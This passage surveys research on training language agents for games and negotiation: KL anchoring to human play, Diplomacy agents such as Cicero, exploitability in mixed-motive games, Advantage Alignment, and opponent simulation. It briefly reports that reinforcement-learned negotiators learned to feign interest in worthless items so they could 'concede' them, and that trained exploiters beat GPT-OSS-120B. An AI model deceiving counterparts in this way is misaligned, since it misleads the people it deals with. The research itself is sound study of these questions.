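Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the moves pay 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the third row of the table:

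| λ | Probabilities of the three moves | Average payoff | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model itself | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| No penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A move that people never make has zero probability under the human model, so the agent's probability of making it stays at zero, however high the reward. This keeps gibberish out of the agent's messages, but it also rules out any good move that the human model gives zero probability.

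Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can reach, and the table shows the same trade-off. Their stronger conclusion, that the best possible reward requires unlimited drift, depends on measuring the divergence the other way round, as KL(ρ, π), which is infinite for any policy that never makes a move that humans sometimes make. In the example, always playing the third move would count as infinite drift, but the usual penalty for it is ln 10, or 2.30. A model that always gave the correct answer in plain English would also count as having drifted infinitely far. The proof is therefore weak evidence that strong play requires strange language. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the result by experiment.

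### Diplomacy with and without human data

Researchers at Meta developed this kind of penalty for Diplomacy, where an agent has to cooperate with other players to win. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA on the version that forbids messages, using self-play and no human games. It beat the best human players in a two-player variant, as expected from the theory of self-play. In the full seven-player game, it did poorly among agents built from human data. That game has many equilibria, and DORA had learned one that human-like players don't follow.

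Wei and colleagues, citing the later Diplomacy work, note that self-play without human data may not produce a good partner for people. Their own example is the basic ultimatum game, with one offer and no private costs. In equilibrium, a player accepts any positive offer, but people refuse offers they find insulting. An agent trained only against copies of itself would make such offers to people and often end up with nothing.

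In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus with the KL penalty, using a model of human play as the anchor. The method allows for players who stay close to the human model to different degrees, but the agent itself uses a small λ, so it plays mostly for payoff. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

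Cicero added messages later that year. It used the same kind of planning to choose its own moves and predict those of others, and a language model trained on human games wrote messages to fit the plan. Some filters then checked the messages for nonsense, such as contradictions of the game's history, and another estimated how each message would change other players' moves and blocked messages likely to hurt Cicero's position. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

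These results are good evidence that agents anchored to human play do well among people. They don't isolate the penalty's effect, because Cicero also had its planner and filters. They also don't measure exploitability, because Cicero's opponents were playing to win an ordinary game and nobody trained an opponent to beat Cicero.

### Whether the anchor protects against exploitation

The best argument for the anchor is that it keeps an agent in familiar situations. An agent that still uses ordinary English will have learned what strangers' messages mean, and it will have fewer private conventions that an outsider could discover and exploit. The penalty also stabilises training, as the magnet did for the lopsided rock-paper-scissors player.

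However, a human anchor passes on human habits, and opponents can learn those. Suppose people play rock-paper-scissors just as the lopsided player does. Two copies of an agent play each other under a penalty for leaving this pattern. The table shows the policy at which neither copy can do better by changing its own, after counting the penalty:

| λ | Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
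| Human model itself | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 49 / 32 / 19 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 42 / 38 / 20 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 33 / 39 / 29 | 0.06 |

With a strong penalty, the player keeps nearly all of the human weakness. Weakening the penalty removes most of it, but if the penalty's weight λ is too small, the player may start cycling again. The exploiter has no such penalty, so it can choose paper every time.

The same warning applies to free text, as the experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows. Their imitation model was as close to human play as they could make it, and the agent they trained against it was in effect an exploiter. The imitation model scored 4.2 points against this agent, compared with about 5.5 against an equal, and the agent scored 8.3 out of 10 when it used simulated look-ahead. Lewis and colleagues had noticed that imitation produced negotiators who were too willing to compromise. The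 reinforcement-learned agents also learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could later "concede" them, which shows that ordinary language leaves plenty of room for deception.

Most current language agents are anchored to the original language model rather than to a model of how people play the game. The original model has its own weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted false claims about the rules. Penalizing an agent for moving away from the original model makes these weaknesses harder to unlearn.

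The penalty also applies to the average divergence over the agent's training games. Suppose a phrase turns up in one training game in a million. After reading it, the anchor would accept a ruinous offer 0.1 percent of the time, but the trained agent, through some side effect of training, always accepts. Although the divergence in that situation is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, it adds only 0.000007 per game to the average, and an exploiter can write the phrase in every game.

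A limit that held in every situation would give a real guarantee. In a game with a single move and payoffs between −1 and 1, if the divergence never exceeds ε, then

e(π) ≤ e(ρ) + 2 × √(ε/2)

The agent's exploitability can therefore exceed its anchor's by only a limited amount, but that amount grows with every message. The formula also requires the human model's exploitability, which nobody can compute when moves are free text.

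None of these drift studies compared an exploiter trained against an anchored agent with one trained against the same agent without its anchor. The closest evidence from exact exploitability measurements comes from Rudolph and colleagues, whose small networks reached low exploitability with a bonus for randomness. That bonus works like an anchor that favors no move over another, so the result is weak evidence about anchoring to human habits. The *Among Us* crewmates faced trained opponents, but only with the penalty applied to both sides.

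In Kuhn poker, a developer could train the same language model by self-play with several values of λ, including zero, then compute and compare the exact exploitability of each version. In a free-text game, the developer would have to train a separate exploiter against each version, with the same budget for each and little or no penalty on the exploiters' own language.

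## Exploitability and cooperation in mixed-motive games

To find out whether an anchor makes an agent harder to exploit, a developer has to score each version of the agent. The exploitability formula provides a score only in two-player zero-sum games. Many jobs for language agents, such as agreeing on a price or dividing up work, are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. An opponent in such a game can earn more without hurting the target, or hurt the target without gaining. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as exploitation before they can measure it.

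### Best responses that do little harm

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. As before, two cooperators earn 3 each per round, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and the target plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

The opponent that earns the most against this target cooperates for 19 rounds and defects in the last, when the target can no longer retaliate. It scores 62 and the target scores 57. The opponent that lowers the target's score most defects in every round, which limits the target to 19 but earns the opponent only 24. The definition of exploitability depends on the same opponent doing both, as it would in a zero-sum game.

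A program can still calculate NashConv for such a game, but it can rank a lower-scoring pair of players ahead of a higher-scoring one. Two players who always defect score 20 each and have a NashConv of 0, because neither can gain by switching. Two tit-for-tat players score 60 each but have a NashConv of 4, because each could gain 2 by defecting in the last round.

### Three substitutes

The first substitute compares the target's worst result with the payoff it could have guaranteed itself, which game theorists call its security value:

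μ = max over π of [ min over σ of u₁(π, σ) ]

shortfall = μ − min over σ of u₁(π, σ)

Here u₁ is the target's payoff and u₂ is the opponent's. In 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, μ is 20, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, and an opponent who always defects never lets the player get more than 1.

The other two substitutes use the payoffs from mutual cooperation, c₁ for the target and c₂ for the opponent. One measures how much more than c₂ an opponent can earn, and the other how far the target falls below c₁ when its opponent plays a best response:

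opponent's extra gain = max over σ of u₂(π, σ) − c₂

target's loss = c₁ − u₁(π, BR(π))

In a zero-sum game the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. If c₁ is then set to the value of the game and c₂ to its negative, all three formulas give the ordinary exploitability. In the prisoner's dilemma they give very different results:

| Target's policy | Shortfall from the guaranteed 20 | Opponent's extra gain over 60 | Target's loss from 60 |
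|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Always defect | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Constant defection is the safest policy under the first two measures, although it scores 37 points less than tit-for-tat against a self-interested opponent. Only the measure of the target's loss includes the points lost by not cooperating.

The opponent's extra gain can also be small when the harm to the target is large. In Trust-and-Split, the bargaining game in which a trained exploiter beat GPT-OSS-120B, an opponent can gain at most 5 points per round over honest cooperation while the target loses all 50. A related idea is unbeatability, which means that no opponent averages a higher payoff than the player in an endless game. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) proves that a certain rule for imitating others is unbeatable in one class of symmetric games.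 However, constant defection is also unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, so an unbeatable player may still do badly.

The shortfall misses a different kind of exploitation, which can occur in the game of Chicken. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) uses a version in which each player either yields or insists. If both yield, each gets 0.5, and if both insist, each gets 0. If only one insists, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. Against an opponent that always insists, the target gets 0.25 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so a target that learns from experience will yield. Its security value is also 0.25, so its shortfall is zero. But if the players had taken turns insisting, each would have averaged 0.625. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore call an agent non-exploitable if opponents have no incentive to choose a strategy that keeps it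 from earning more than a fair payoff.

One candidate for the fair payoff is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, this means taking turns. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, designed a method that lets both players approach this outcome without knowing the payoffs in advance. The average loss per round halves only when the number of rounds increases about eightfold, and they prove that no method can do much better.

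### What one point of exposure buys

Tit-for-tat scores 19 points over 20 rounds against a constant defector, one fewer than another defector would score, because it cooperates in the first round. With a cooperative partner it scores 60, which is 40 more than each player gets when both always defect. The one-point loss doesn't grow with the length of the game, but the gain from cooperation does, reaching 400 points over 200 rounds.

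Whether the trade is worth making depends on the opponents. If a share p of them play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, a tit-for-tat player averages 60p + 19(1 − p) points and a constant defector averages 24p + 20(1 − p). Tit-for-tat does better whenever p is above 1/37, or about 3 percent. If the cooperative opponents never retaliate, tit-for-tat does worse, because a constant defector scores 100 points against each of them.

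### Ordinary training makes agents greedy

Piche and colleagues trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary self-play, with each player rewarded for its own score. The games were Trust-and-Split, the prisoner's dilemma, and a split game without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt called the moves A and B so that the models could not simply repeat what they had read about the game.

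In each round of the split game without messages, two players divide three kinds of item, with ten of each kind. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. The players submit requests, and the software divides each kind of item by the same rule as in Trust-and-Split. The players do best by giving each item to whoever values it more.

Every model ended up earning what two greedy players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above that level and drifted down to it. In the two split games, the Qwen models briefly did better before falling to that level, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. The trained agents asked for every item, including those worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins, since lying gains nothing against a player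 who will ask for everything.

This happens because defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if it defects. Each update makes defection more likely unless the other player already retaliates. The training succeeded by zero-sum standards, because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium and neither player falls below its security value. But each player earns 1 per round instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated.

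Rewarding each player for the sum of both scores prevents the collapse. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 of a possible 50 when playing each other. However, they kept cooperating with defectors, who took advantage of them.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier developed with other colleagues for small networks. Ordinary training makes a move more probable in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better than usual the agent did after making it. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage with

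credit in round t = A_t + β × γ × B_t × [ Σ over k < t of γ^(t−k) × A_k ]

A_t is the agent's advantage and B_t is the other player's. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more because γ is below 1. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and in the second round the agent makes a generous offer that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +2, the extra term is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 4.86 and the total credit is 3.86, so training makes the offer more likely. If the first-round advantage was −2, the total credit is −5.86 and the offer becomes less likely. Ordinary training would give the offer a credit of −1 in both cases. The extra term therefore encourages generosity after good treatment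 and discourages it after bad treatment, a pattern similar to tit-for-tat.

The method assumes that the other player tends to choose whatever earns it more reward, so an agent that reciprocates good and bad treatment gives that player a reason to cooperate. Training requires the other player's rewards, but the trained agent sees only what any player sees. If β is too large, an agent can earn credit by making its own results worse, because a negative sum multiplied by harm to the other player is positive.

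During training the agent also played about half its games against stored earlier versions of itself. In tests with three seeds, removing these games made the agents greedy in the split game without messages but did no harm in Trust-and-Split. Setting β to 0 made them greedy in all three games.

### Results against cooperators and defectors

The table gives the average payoff per round for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with eight random seeds. "Reciprocal" means an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. In the game without messages, cooperators and defectors followed fixed rules, and two cooperators playing each other would earn 127.5 each. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were agents trained on the sum of the scores, and the defectors were agents trained the ordinary way.

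| Pair | Split game without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two reciprocal agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Reciprocal agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Reciprocal agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

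A player who always asks for everything is guaranteed at least half the items, so the security values are the payoffs that two defectors get, 82.5 and 27.5. Against a defector, the cooperators earned 14.2 and 10.0 points less than these values, and the reciprocal agents earned 0.5 and 1.3 less. With each other, the reciprocal agents earned 27.3 and 14.1 more than their security values. Like tit-for-tat, they lost little to defectors and gained much from cooperating. A defector also has no reason to keep defecting against them, since it earns 86.5 that way and could earn about 110 by playing as they do.

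The reciprocal agents took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split this hurt both sides. The reciprocal agents earned 44.9, whereas two full cooperators would have earned 49.9 each.

In both split games, two of the eight seeds turned greedy, which the averages don't show. If those two earned the defectors' payoff when playing with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 119 and 46. The greedy seeds also make the group look slightly safer, because a greedy agent loses nothing to a defector. Without them, the shortfalls would probably be about 0.7 and 1.7.

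### An exploiter that learned to cooperate

A defector with a fixed strategy is a weak test, so Piche and colleagues also trained new exploiters against the frozen reciprocal agents in Trust-and-Split. These exploiters used the same model and training method as the ones that had beaten GPT-OSS-120B, but they couldn't raise their payoff by cheating. They learned to cooperate instead, which is the best response to an agent that punishes greed.

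This is good evidence that a self-interested opponent of this kind gains nothing by cheating, but it doesn't show how much the agents could lose. Each exploiter was rewarded for its own score, so training did not favor opponents that hurt the target at their own expense. When the target plays tit-for-tat, a self-interested exploiter leaves it with 57 points and a spiteful one leaves it with 19. Rewarding an exploiter for lowering the target's score would give a lower bound on how much the agents could lose. The exploiters also started from the same model as their targets, so they may share blind spots.

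Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no worst-case guarantee, which they say is hard to define when payoffs don't add up to zero. However, the security value of Trust-and-Split is easy to calculate. Nobody can yet rule out a message that would push the agents far below it.

The method is also fragile. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three seeds of Olmo3 7B Instruct broke down after about 400 training steps and began writing malformed answers. Nobody adjusted the settings for Olmo3, so the method might still work there. The failed Qwen seeds drifted too, and often stopped following the required answer format. All three games had two players. In a larger group, punishing a defector might also punish the cooperators.

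A prompt can't easily replace the training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't achieve robust cooperation in the split games, even though its prompts explained what cooperating and defecting meant.

### Whether safe play is too cautious

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed policies designed to be safe against the worst opponent can be far too conservative when the same two sides negotiate repeatedly. It argues that an agent should instead adapt to the opponent it meets.

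They support this by proving that no policy is best against every opponent in their two negotiation games. For any policy, they construct an opponent that accepts a deal only if the first message is the one the policy is least likely to send. With M possible messages, the policy sends that message with probability at most 1/M. A player who knew the required message could always send it and take all the gains from the deal.

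The proof is correct but supports the claim only weakly. Rock-paper-scissors also has no policy that is best against every opponent, yet an even mixture is not too cautious in that game. An agent that adapts would also fail against the password opponent unless it happened to guess the message. The prisoner's dilemma supports the claim better, because constant defection is perfectly safe but earns only 24 points against a tit-for-tat player, while cooperation would earn 60.

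Their experiments are more persuasive. In one game, a seller with a cost of 43 bargains with a buyer whose budget is 63, so a deal creates 20 points to share. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, played 20 negotiations in a row, their results mostly did not improve, even though each could read the earlier negotiations. The researchers' method adds four steps before each message:

1. Summarise how the opponent behaved in earlier negotiations.
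2. Think of five strategies and write a message for each.
3. For each message, simulate the rest of the negotiation, with a language model playing the opponent in the light of that summary.
4. Send the message whose simulation ended best.

The method adapts fictitious play to conversation. It was tested with three further models (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3) in both roles of the price game and both seats of a trading game. It raised the average reward in all 12 comparisons and beat the other methods in 11, though some margins were very small and each result averages only 10 runs. In the trading game, where both sides can gain, the players' combined payoff was highest when both used the method.

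The opponents could adapt, and some used published methods for learning between games. But nobody trained an opponent to beat the simulating agent, so the experiments give little evidence about how exploitable it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues also present a proof that the loss from an imperfect simulation is at most the sum of its errors over the opponent's turns, but their argument seems to support only a limit of twice that sum. With five turns and an error of 0.05 on each, that limit would be half of the reward scale. An opponent could make the errors much larger by behaving one way until the agent has learned its habits and then changing.

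### Regret and stubborn opponents

Liu, Wang and colleagues motivate their method with the guarantee that fictitious play with some added randomness has low regret against any sequence of opponent behaviour. Regret compares a player's total payoff with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, taking the opponent's actual moves as given.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) explains that regret can mislead in repeated games when it is calculated as if the opponent's moves would have stayed the same. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate for 20 rounds score 60 each. Each calculates that constant defection would have earned 100 against the other's 20 cooperative moves, a regret of 40. But a constant defector would have earned only 24, because the other player would have retaliated. If both players keep this kind of regret low,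 the only outcome they can settle on is mutual defection.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues propose comparing what a player earns with what the best alternative would earn, given how the opponent would react to it. In the example, the best alternative earns 62, so the regret is 2 and doesn't grow with the length of the game. They prove that a player can keep this regret low only if there are limits on how much strategies depend on memory. The low-regret guarantee for fictitious play therefore doesn't show that an agent will cooperate, and it doesn't cover a language model choosing among five messages.

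An agent that responds well to its opponent's habits gives the opponent an incentive to adopt habits that exploit this. Suppose a seller in the price game refuses every offer below 62. A buyer that simulated this seller accurately would find that it could get either 1 point or nothing, and would take the 1 point every time. The seller is playing the bully's strategy from Chicken. The buyer's shortfall is zero, because it could never guarantee itself a deal, but it gets 1 point where an even split would give it 10.

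### Whether the trade-off is real

In the prisoner's dilemma, safety and cooperation appear to conflict mostly because the policies being compared are unconditional. An agent that always cooperates can be exploited, and one that always defects gives up the gains from cooperation. Tit-for-tat avoids nearly all of both losses by making its behaviour depend on the opponent's. The reciprocal agents show that training can produce a similar policy in a game with free-text messages, but conditional policies still face three difficulties.

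An agent can only punish what it detects. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after each round, so an agent can discover a lie before the next one. In many negotiations, an agent never learns the other side's true budget. If the players meet only once, they also can't punish each other in a later round.

Finding out what kind of opponent one has can also lower a player's score. DiGiovanni and Tewari repeat an example with two possible opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, one that always cooperates and one that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Over 20 rounds, the best possible scores against them are 100 and 62. A player who defects in every round scores 100 against the first and 24 against the second. A player who cooperates until the last round scores 62 against both. Each player falls 38 points short of the best score against one of the opponents, and no policy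 can match the best response to both. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves a more general result. In some repeated games, whatever strategy a learner uses, some adaptive partner will leave it worse off than the best of a few simple strategies would have.

Exploitability is hardest to measure in games with several fair outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and otherwise they get nothing. The first outcome has the larger total and the second is more equal, so either could count as the cooperative one. The target's loss relative to mutual cooperation depends on which outcome the tester picks as the benchmark.

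Stastny and colleagues trained small agents with a method resembling tit-for-tat and found that agents that had learned different ideas of fairness often failed to cooperate when paired. Agents that could switch between ideas of fairness did much better, but an inflexible partner could always get its way. In this game, a flexible first player who meets an opponent that only ever chooses S gets 2 by giving in and nothing by holding out, so an opponent who knows this has no reason to consider B. The first player's willingness to give in prevents deadlock, but it is also what the opponent exploits.

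The experiments in Trust-and-Split mostly avoid this problem, because giving the coins to whoever values them more also treats both players equally on average. Price negotiations have this problem because every price from 43 to 63 in the buyer and seller's game is efficient, but the buyer prefers the low end and the seller prefers the high end.

DiGiovanni and Tewari offer a partial remedy, an algorithm that adapts to its opponent but switches to enforcing a fair outcome when it sees evidence of exploitation. For this to deter an opponent, the punishment has to cost more than cheating gains:

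K × u₂ > K × μ₂ + r

Here K is the number of punishment rounds, u₂ is the opponent's fair payoff per round, μ₂ is its security value and r is its gain from cheating once. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 2 and each punishment round costs 2, so one round only cancels the gain and two rounds make cheating a net loss. They prove that opponents who try to exploit the algorithm keep losing by doing so. The proof assumes a short list of moves and payoffs that both players know. A language agent haggling with a stranger doesn't know the other side's budget, so it can't tell an unfair demand from an honest limit.
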